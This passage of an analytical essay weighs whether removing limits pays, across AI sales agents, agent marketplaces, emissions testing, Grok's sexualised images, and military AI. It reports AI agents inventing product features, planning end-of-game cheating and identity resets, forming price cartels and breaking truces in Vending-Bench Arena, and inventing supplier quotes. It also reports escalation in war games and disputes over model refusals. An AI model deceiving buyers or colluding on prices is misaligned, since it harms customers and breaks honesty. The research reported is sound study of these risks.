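El and Zou also tested Llama's pitches on people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This is very close to the simulated result, which is good evidence that the simulated customers' preferences among pitches resembled real people's. But only 38 people made the choices, about 49 products, so the figure is less certain than it would be with 925 independent answers. The result also doesn't show that people preferred the false claims.

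El and Zou's simulated customers never received a product. One pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. A real buyer who received hard plastic could return the case, write a bad review or complain to a regulator, but the simulated customers could not. The experiment therefore estimates part of the gross gain, g, in the formula and leaves out how customers, rivals and courts respond afterward.

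The falsehoods may be a side effect of the training rather than the reason it worked, as with the political chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to persuade. A firm that trains a sales agent only to make sales could therefore be liable for false claims it never wanted and gained little from.

When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, it rejected their election job as unsafe but let them train for sales and social media. Fine-tuning an open-weight model requires no such approval.

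### What ratings and deposits change

Markets punish deception best when buyers can judge a product soon after they get it, expect to buy again, and can tell others who sold it. Liability helps when the seller has assets and a fixed address. A scam advertiser who changes names every week escapes nearly all of these pressures. Several simulations have added some of them to markets run by AI agents.

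*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which AI merchants wrote listings after seeing some of their product's real features and their rivals' listings. Under competitive pressure, the merchants invented features in 63–80% of listings, depending on the model, despite instructions to be honest. The simulated buyers preferred listings with more attractive features, so the simulation rewarded lying by design. The result is evidence about how AI sellers respond to such an incentive, but not about how easily shoppers are deceived.

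The marketplace in this simulation cannot check whether a jacket is really waterproof. It sees only complaints, including some that satisfied buyers make by mistake. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that lowers a seller's rating after each round:

penalty = k(1 + λR) × max(0, D − t)

Here D is the share of buyers who complain, t is the share the marketplace forgives, R is the seller's current rating from 0 to 1, k sets the overall severity, and λ makes the penalty harsher for highly rated sellers. The study's settings are roughly t = 0.075 and λ = 3.6. If 5% of buyers complain, the seller loses nothing. If 17.5% complain, a seller rated 0 loses 0.1k and a seller rated 1 loses 0.46k. Buyers tend to scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each lie from a trusted seller produces fewer complaints, and the harsher penalty compensates for this.

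The penalty protected buyers by steering them away from dishonest merchants with low ratings. To change the merchants' behaviour, Yang and colleagues also reminded them to think about possible causes whenever their rating fell. With both the penalty and the reminder, every model tested invented far fewer features than when lying had no effect on its rating. AI sellers may need someone to point out the connection between a lie and a lost sale, which a human shopkeeper would probably notice without help.

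Ratings alone had much less effect in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 from honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 from passing off a low-quality one as high-quality, which cost the buyer $4. When asked about their plans, all the sellers said they intended to cheat near the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them, and 63% considered starting again under a new identity. Human sellers also cheat more before leaving a market. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site.

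Sellers could then put down a deposit, which a buyer could claim by proving that the product was not as advertised. The deposit on a high-quality product was $8, so a seller who made $6 by cheating lost $2 overall if caught. If buyers challenge a quarter of the fakes, cheating earns an average of $6 − 0.25 × $8 = $4, the same as honesty. If they challenge more than that, honesty earns more.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
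|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |

Sellers as a group earned more because buyers trusted them enough to buy more. An enforceable agreement should have this effect in negative-sum competition, although each figure averages only five runs of one model. But when sellers faced a price war, counterfeit sales were about as common with deposits as without. Lei and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers in which deposits also reduced cheating.

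Markets punish dishonest sellers least when buyers cannot judge quality even after the sale, as with many car repairs and medical treatments. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such services with GPT-5.1. The AI sellers got away with widespread fraud even in repeated dealings, because the AI buyers looked mostly at price, and reputation helped only slightly. If people let agents like these shop for them, dishonest sellers may lose fewer customers than they do now.

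### When customers want the rule broken

Reviews and repeat purchases enforce a rule only if customers want it enforced. Drivers who need an emissions test usually want to pass it, however much their car pollutes. In New York State, private garages carry out the tests at fixed prices, so they cannot attract drivers with a discount. But a garage may win years of repair work from a driver by passing a car that pollutes too much.

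Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests at 11,423 of these garages. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, from an average of 93%. Since only 7% of cars failed, each additional competitor led garages to pass about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

Several comparisons suggest that competition caused this leniency. Garages that tested only an organisation's own fleet, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. Nearly all of the effect came from cars built before 2001, which were easier to pass dishonestly because the rules tolerated more missing data from the car's computer. Competition had no clear effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. New garages, which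 often went out of business within two years, responded to competition at least three times as strongly as established ones.

A garage that is lenient on emissions tests gains customers by breaking the rule, so r, the loss from disapproval, is negative. The people who dislike the leniency are those who breathe the air, not the customers who pay for the test.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms can test cars in each area. The study used more than 15 million inspections of older cars. When a new competitor arrived, the emissions pass rate at existing firms rose from 90% to about 95%, so they failed about half as many cars. The effect was strongest where a monopoly ended, and firms started becoming more lenient at least six months before the competitor opened.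 Air pollution at nearby monitoring stations rose by about 20%.

The two results are compatible. Barahona and colleagues found almost no effect when they applied Bennett and colleagues' method to Santiago, which already had several competitors. Most of the damage occurs when the first rival enters, so a study of crowded markets measures only the smaller effect of further rivals.

Their model of two competing firms also shows why lenient firms do not stay ahead. Either both firms test honestly or both cheat. They divide the same drivers either way, but when both cheat, both risk losing their licences. An honest firm loses customers to a cheating rival, so each has a reason to cheat if the other does. Barahona and colleagues think only a single operator in each area would solve the problem, since Chile already inspects its testing firms intensively. A monopoly is a drastic remedy, and it works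 here partly because the government sets the price.

Carmakers may respond in the same way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions. These cases didn't depend on AI, but they are relevant because an AI company can also have customers who want something that harms someone else.

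### Agents that agree to keep prices high

Sellers can also overcharge customers by agreeing not to compete. US law forbids rivals to fix prices together, but proving a violation requires evidence of an agreement. Two pricing programs may separately learn that a price cut provokes retaliation, and keep prices high without communicating. The economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs do this in simulations. Sara Fish and colleagues found in 2024 that pricing agents built on large language models also reached high prices quickly, although nobody had told them to collude.

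The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software around 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues had to infer from pricing patterns which stations were using it. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose, at customers' expense, only if both had adopted the software. The station that adopted first therefore gained little over its rival.

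AI agents have colluded much more openly in recent tests. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark from the company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and tries to make as much money as possible. The score is an average over five runs (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

In one Arena contest, three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Suppose the three models would together sell 300 bottles at about that price. If they keep the agreement and share the sales equally, each makes a profit of $65. If Sol undercuts the others and every customer buys from the cheapest seller, Sol makes $192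 until the others respond.

A seller that had refused to join the cartel could have charged $2.14 too. Price-fixing therefore does not fit the claim that unscrupulous sellers beat restrained ones, because a seller outside the cartel can undercut it. The cartel's members gain mainly at the expense of customers.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 broke 11 such truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved towards price-fixing. TechFeed gives final balances for a July round of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi. Opus 5 broke the most truces and came second, while Kimi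 broke the fewest and came last, but three models are too few to show whether breaking truces increases profit.

Other results from the benchmark are mixed. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in Arena and earned just over $8,000 in the solo test, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Collusion cannot explain the solo score, because a model running alone has no rivals to collude with.

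In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 colluded less than earlier Claude models, showed none of their deceptive or power-seeking behaviour, and made much less money. It also fell for scam suppliers, so incompetence as well as restraint may explain its lower earnings. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8's successor in the tests, formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, more often than Opus 4.8 did.

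By contrast, Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, the benchmark results don't consistently show the less honest model winning. Testing whether dishonesty helps would require running the same model with and without a rule against lying, while keeping everything else the same.

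Enforcement has concentrated on software that several competitors share. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software used private data from rival landlords to recommend rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using rivals' current private data to recommend rents, and could train its models on rivals' private data only if it was at least a year old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. A California law that took effect in January 2026 restricts the use of shared pricing algorithms in agreements between competitors.

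These measures make it harder for sellers to coordinate through a common supplier. Prosecutors could also easily use Sol's email about a $2.15 price floor as evidence of an attempted agreement if a company's agent sent it in a real market. Cases where two companies' separate agents never communicate but learn not to undercut each other remain difficult, because a prosecutor can show that customers paid more but can't show an agreement.

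### Whether stricter AI companies lose customers

AI companies are themselves a test of whether restraint reduces sales. Anthropic restricts the use of its models more tightly than most of its rivals do, and has fallen out with the Pentagon over those limits. Elon Musk's xAI has promoted its chatbot, Grok, as less restricted. OpenAI is between the two on many issues.

By early 2026, Anthropic was succeeding commercially even with its tighter limits. In February it reported annualized revenue of $14 billion. OpenAI's had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. Bloomberg reported that xAI took in about $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, a rate of roughly $430 million a year. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on access to language models in 2025, compared with 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google.

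These figures cannot show how the limits affected sales. Anthropic sells largely to businesses, many of which use its models to write software. A programmer who wants help with a database will rarely meet a refusal, so the limits may hardly matter to the customers who provide most of its revenue. OpenAI has far more consumers, and xAI entered the market later than both. The companies also differ in how they count sales made through cloud providers.

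Limits could attract some buyers. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website does not want it to insult people or produce sexual images, and may pay more for a model that refuses. But Anthropic might have grown even faster with looser rules. The comparison shows that strict companies can compete, but not whether strictness slightly helps or hurts them.

A better test is a company that changes its limits but keeps the same product and customers. Grok's case came close to this in January 2026.

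### What Grok's looser limits brought in

In late December 2025, users of xAI's social network, X, began replying to photographs of women and asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok often generated the images and posted them publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate depends on the group's definition of a sexualised image, but even a much lower figure would mean abuse on a huge scale.

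Grok did not obviously lose users. Reuters, citing the research firm Apptopia, reported that Grok's share of the US chatbot market rose from 14% in December to about 18% in January. xAI also announced on 6 January that it had raised $20 billion. Neither figure isolates the effect of the images, because Grok's share was already climbing fast, from below 2% a year earlier, and investors had probably agreed to most of the funding before the scandal.

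Regulators reacted within days, faster than they had to scam ads. On 9 January X made the image tools in Grok's replies available only to paying subscribers, and the British government objected that this turned an abuse into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January. X then said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

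The users who asked for these pictures got what they wanted, like drivers who get a dishonest emissions certificate. The women in the photographs were harmed, and they could not punish xAI by taking their business elsewhere. Bad publicity may have cost Grok some business customers, but the pressure that changed the product came mainly from governments. The episode is good evidence that governments can make a large company withdraw a feature quickly. It is less clear that xAI came out behind, because nobody outside the company knows what the feature earned.

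The European Union has since turned its objection into a general rule, a ban on AI "nudification" apps that also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and began to apply on 2 December 2026. The ban shuts companies that want to sell such tools out of the European market and takes nothing from those that had already refused to offer them. It can do little about open-weight image models that people run on their own computers. But anyone who wants to make money from an app needs customers to find it and a company to process their payments, and regulators can intervene at either point.

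## Weighing what militaries gain and lose by removing limits

The limits on military AI come mostly from an army's own rules, the laws of war, its allies and the companies that supply its models. An army doesn't need a bank or a platform to reach its targets, so regulators can't stop it by cutting off payments, as they can with an app.

| Limit | What removing it can gain | What removing it can cost |
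|---|---|---|
| A person approves each target | Faster strikes; weapons that work when jamming cuts the radio link | Wrong targets, friendly fire, escalation before anyone can step in |
| A cap on expected civilian deaths | More targets to attack and less time spent on each | Recruits for the enemy, fewer tips from civilians, lost allies |
| Testing before use | New weapons months earlier | Failures in combat and soldiers who stop using the equipment |
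| Bans on certain uses | Planning without asking a supplier's permission | Suppliers and public trust |

These limits are often looser than they sound. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires rigorous testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target.

### Drones that lose their signal

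Ukraine provides the best evidence that giving up some human control can bring a military gain. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so many drones lose contact just before they strike. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar wrote that software able to steer a drone without its pilot raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% would cut the average number of drones needed to hit one target from about 6.7 to 1.3.

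Those figures come from experience at the front rather than a controlled test, but a gain that large is probably real. In most of these systems, a pilot still chooses the target and the software only flies the last stretch. The gain comes from automating the steering, so it is weak evidence for letting software decide whom to kill.

Both sides also fly drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable that unspools behind them. The cable cannot be jammed, so the pilot keeps control until impact. It adds weight, limits range and can snag, but it gives an army that insists on human control much of the same benefit. Each side has copied the other's successful drones within months, so matching, m, is high.

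The benefit of skipping tests is less obvious. Jamming changes so quickly that a drone approved after a year of trials may be obsolete when it arrives, so there is good reason to test at the front instead. But a weapon that hasn't been tested against real jamming may be useless. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukraine's security service had stopped using Altius attack drones, made by the American company Anduril, because they crashed and missed their targets.

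An older case shows how automation can endanger an army's own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It recommended more human control. Iraqi aircraft hardly flew during that war, so even with a low error rate, most of the aircraft the system identified as hostile could be friendly.

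### More targets in Gaza

Aviv Kochavi, who led Israel's armed forces until January 2023, said that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that an AI system had produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. Israeli officials had complained of running out of targets in earlier campaigns, so the supply of targets may well have been the main limit on bombing.

The most detailed account of AI targeting after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 comes from +972 Magazine and Local Call, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers in 2024. The officers said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a sample check had found it right about 90% of the time. Some said they spent around 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm the target was a man.

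If that accuracy held across the list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were there by mistake. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve the whole list in just over 200 hours. An army can therefore keep a human approval step but lose most of the benefit of having one.

The officers also said that, early in the war, the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. The New York Times separately reported an order from 7 October that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike. AI did not cause this change, but when AI lengthens the target list, the list does more harm if the army also accepts more deaths for each name.

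Israel's military disputes this account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that analysts had to examine each target independently, and that officers weighed the expected civilian harm before every strike. It acknowledged to the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement after 7 October but said it had obeyed the law. Both sides agree that software helped sort people and that humans approved strikes, but they disagree about how carefully those humans checked. Outsiders would need the approval records to settle that question.

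Neither account shows that a faster supply of targets produced a better military result. Israel killed most of Hamas's senior commanders and badly damaged its forces, but in January 2025 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said Hamas had recruited almost as many new militants as it had lost. That was an intelligence assessment, and nobody can say how many would have joined during a more restrained campaign. Still, it suggests that a shortage of targets was not what kept Israel from winning.

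Israel's loss of support abroad was limited. Britain suspended about 30 of its 350 arms export licences for Israel in September 2024. In August 2025, Germany stopped approving exports of weapons that Israel could use in Gaza, but it lifted the restriction that November. The United States, Israel's main supplier, kept sending most of what Israel wanted. An army with a less committed supplier might have lost much more support for the same conduct.

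### Faster targeting in the Iran war

In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States used Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data. Maven included Claude, Anthropic's language model. *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (McNamee) cites a Washington Post report that Maven was providing real-time targeting and ranking targets by priority. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said that work that once took hours or days now took seconds with AI tools, and that people always made the final decision on what to shoot.

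Earlier evidence supports the claim about speed. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that a US Army unit using Maven could match the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of 2,000. But Bloomberg reported the same year that soldiers in that unit correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Recognition software has probably improved a good deal since then.

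On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people by Iranian counts. The New York Times reported that a preliminary US inquiry held American forces responsible and blamed outdated information about the site, which had once been part of a military base. The report did not blame AI. But the case shows that speed helps little when the data are wrong. A planner who approves hundreds of targets a day also has less time to check whether a building's use has changed.

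Nobody has published a comparison of similar operations planned with and without these tools. The US military's account is good evidence that AI saves staff time, and perhaps that it allowed more strikes early in the war. It provides almost no evidence about whether those strikes brought the United States closer to what it wanted from Iran.

### Does indiscriminate force work?

Researchers have compared places that suffered heavy force in older wars with similar places that did not. They call violence selective when a force picks out individuals it suspects, and indiscriminate when it attacks people because of where they live or what group they belong to. Selective violence gives civilians a reason to stay out of a rebellion. If bombs fall on everyone in a village, staying out offers no protection, and joining the rebels may even be safer.

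*Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) tested this with records of more than 10,000 South Vietnamese hamlets. American officers had rated each hamlet on a five-point scale from full government control to full control by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. The study counted a hamlet as bombed if at least one air attack landed within two kilometres of it in September 1969. It then compared bombed and unbombed hamlets that had started with the same rating.

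| Control in July 1969 | Moved towards the government by December: not bombed | Moved towards the government by December: bombed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate government | 11.7% | 0.7% |
| Contested | 29.1% | 22.9% |
| Moderate insurgent | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Full insurgent | 49.3% | 26.3% |

In every row, the government gained ground less often where bombs had fallen. This could be because the United States bombed the places where it was already in most trouble. Kocher and colleagues tried to rule this out by allowing for insurgent strength in the surrounding district and by using several other statistical methods, and the result held.

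Dell and Querubin answered the objection more neatly. American computers turned officers' answers about each hamlet into a continuous security score, then rounded it to a whole grade that planners used to target air strikes. Hamlets with nearly identical scores could get different grades, so one just below the threshold received more bombs for almost arbitrary reasons. Bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. Dell and Querubin also compared neighbouring regions under different commands. The strategy that relied on overwhelming firepower seems to have led to more insurgent attacks and worse attitudes towards the Americans than the one that put more effort into winning people over.

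Russia's war in Chechnya seems to show the opposite. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, paired villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar unshelled villages. Insurgent attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. The comparison is more convincing because some of the shelling was close to random. Siroky and Dzutsati describe Russian gunners firing barrages at irregular intervals without evidence of enemy movement, and Good Authority's *Hangover treatments* quotes Lyall's finding that drunkenness explained 29% of the shelling from Russia's main base.

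The findings conflict partly because Lyall counted attacks, while Kocher and colleagues measured who controlled a place. Insurgents don't need to attack anyone in a village they fully control, so a fall in attacks can mean that they are losing or that they have won.

The rebels in the two wars were also organised differently. Lyall suggests that shelling can turn villagers against fighters who bring danger and can't protect them. That works only if villagers can put pressure on the fighters. Chechen groups were small and local, so their neighbours may have been able to influence them. The Viet Cong belonged to a national hierarchy backed by North Vietnam, and a village had much less power over it.

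Lyall's result concerns insurgent attacks in and around shelled villages soon after the shelling. *Random or Retributive?* (2016), another study of Chechnya, argues that short-term, local drops in attacks do not prove that indiscriminate violence defeats a rebellion. Fighters can move to another district, and relatives of the dead may wait before taking revenge.

The amount of force may matter too. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* describes research by the political scientist Yuri Zhukov on 35,130 incidents of government violence in Chechnya between 2000 and 2012, checked against data from 71 other countries. Governments did worst when they used a moderate level of repression, which angered people without crippling the rebels. This implies that a government willing to use enough violence can sometimes succeed, and Russia did eventually suppress the Chechen insurgency.

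Russia relied on sweeps as well as shelling. Lyall found in a later study that insurgent attacks fell more after sweeps by pro-Russian Chechen units than after similar sweeps by Russian soldiers, probably because the Chechens knew who to look for. An army loses that kind of information when it kills civilians carelessly. Andrew Shaver and Jacob Shapiro studied tips to coalition forces in Iraq and found that civilians gave less information after the coalition killed civilians, and more after insurgents did.

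The Vietnam evidence deserves more weight in most settings, because two studies with different methods agree and because control is closer to what both sides were fighting for. Neither war involved AI in the modern sense, but the results suggest that software could help an army by identifying fighters more accurately, since selective force deters people. It could hurt the army by letting it attack thousands of suspects with brief checks and heavy civilian losses, which can look indiscriminate from the ground. People can't protect themselves by staying out of the war if the software might mark them by mistake or if they live next door to someone it has marked.

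### Language models in crisis games

A commander might also use a language model for advice on whether to attack at all. Researchers have tested models by having them play national leaders in simulated crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model play eight invented countries for 14 turns. Each turn, the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from waiting or negotiating to a nuclear strike. All five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and several entered arms races. Nuclear strikes were rare and occurred most often with a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

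That study had no human players, so it couldn't show that people would have been calmer. Max Lamparth and colleagues partly addressed this by giving a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts, working in teams, and to language models that simulated such teams. The experts and the models made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive. The models also barely changed their behaviour when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, which is a serious defect in a tool meant to predict how a particular leader will act.

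In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games between two nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. No model ever surrendered or fully accommodated its opponent, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no time limit but became far more aggressive as a known deadline approached. A military that tested it only in games with no time limit would have approved it on misleading evidence.

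The most useful result on the question of advantage is that simulated nuclear use seldom made the other side back down. Escalation mostly led to more escalation, as happens in negative-sum competition. But simulated leaders lose nothing when a city is destroyed, and a game's rules can make dramatic moves too attractive. The models in all three studies are also older than those now in use. The studies are good evidence that small changes in a model's situation can change its restraint, but they don't reliably show how often a real crisis would go wrong with AI advisers. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That keeps human approval where errors would do the most harm, though a hurried official could still approve bad advice.

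### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Militaries buy their most capable language models from private companies, which may set their own limits on how the models are used. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. An official complained in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the two categories had large grey areas, and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate each case or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking a task. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the language.

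Anthropic refused on 26 February. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current AI was "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, the German broadcaster DW reported. But he said the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, according to Common Dreams.

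If the Pentagon and Anthropic meant what they said, neither wanted the uses they were arguing about. The Pentagon stood to gain certainty that a supplier would not interrupt an operation, and freedom to change its mind later. Anthropic wanted a limit that would still apply if the Pentagon changed its mind.

The government's response went well beyond ending a contract. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said that military contractors could not do business with the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude presented a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

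### Who took the work, and on what terms

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within a day of the order against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two prohibitions and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI said it would provide the models only through the cloud, keep its safety software in place and involve staff with security clearances. It also said Anthropic should not have been designated a risk.

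OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows use for "all lawful purposes". It bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Because current policy does not require a person to approve every target, this forbids less than a flat ban would. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that the promised protection against surveillance was also misleading. On 2 March OpenAI published an added clause that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies.

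OpenAI's stronger protection is probably technical. A model that runs in the cloud rather than on the weapon can't easily guide a drone that has lost its signal, and OpenAI can monitor for forbidden uses. This protection lasts only as long as OpenAI is willing to enforce it against a customer that has just shown it will punish suppliers who refuse its demands.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to use their technology on classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and the startup Reflection. The companies accepted "any lawful use", according to a New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) also lists Oracle.

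### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public criticism. Her order, the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), calls the government's record "slim". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after designating it, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

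A week after the ruling, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). The other designation rested on a 2018 procurement law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could review it.

That court upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage" a system or otherwise manipulate it to disrupt its use. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The majority also noted that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed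 Claude's use in a military operation already under way. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

The rulings conflict over motive, but both can stand because they concern separate designations. The appeals court's reasoning matters more to other suppliers because, if a model's refusals can count as a risk of manipulation, any company that trains a model to decline military tasks could face the same label, even if it discloses every limit in advance. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that this gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military cannot depend on a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses. That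 is a strong reason for the military to choose another vendor, but a weaker reason to discourage other customers from using the first one.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to do so. Meanwhile, the exclusion stands. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relays a BBC report from early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, later than planned.

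### What setting limits cost the supplier

The lost contract itself was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. Its main Pentagon agreement, signed in 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years. That is at most $100 million a year, about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualised revenue the company reported in February.

The larger danger was that other customers would leave. Anthropic's finance chief told the California court in March that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Several defence technology firms stopped using Claude, and the appeals court accepted in April that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But the ban was narrower than Hegseth had first announced. Government lawyers told the California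 court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, as the law firm Wiley records in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

Refusing also won Anthropic some customers. People angry at OpenAI's deal pushed the Claude app to first place in Apple's App Store, The Decoder reported. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much those users spend or how many business customers stayed away, so the total cost of its refusal is unknown. Anthropic, with billions in other revenue, could evidently afford it, but a small firm that sold mainly to the military could have gone bankrupt.

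Replacing Anthropic's products was also difficult for the Pentagon. In March, a Pentagon official said it would take more than a month just to start replacing those in use in Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Scientific American explains that technicians had to remove Claude from each system separately and that every replacement needed security approval. Soldiers also had to learn how a different model tends to fail.

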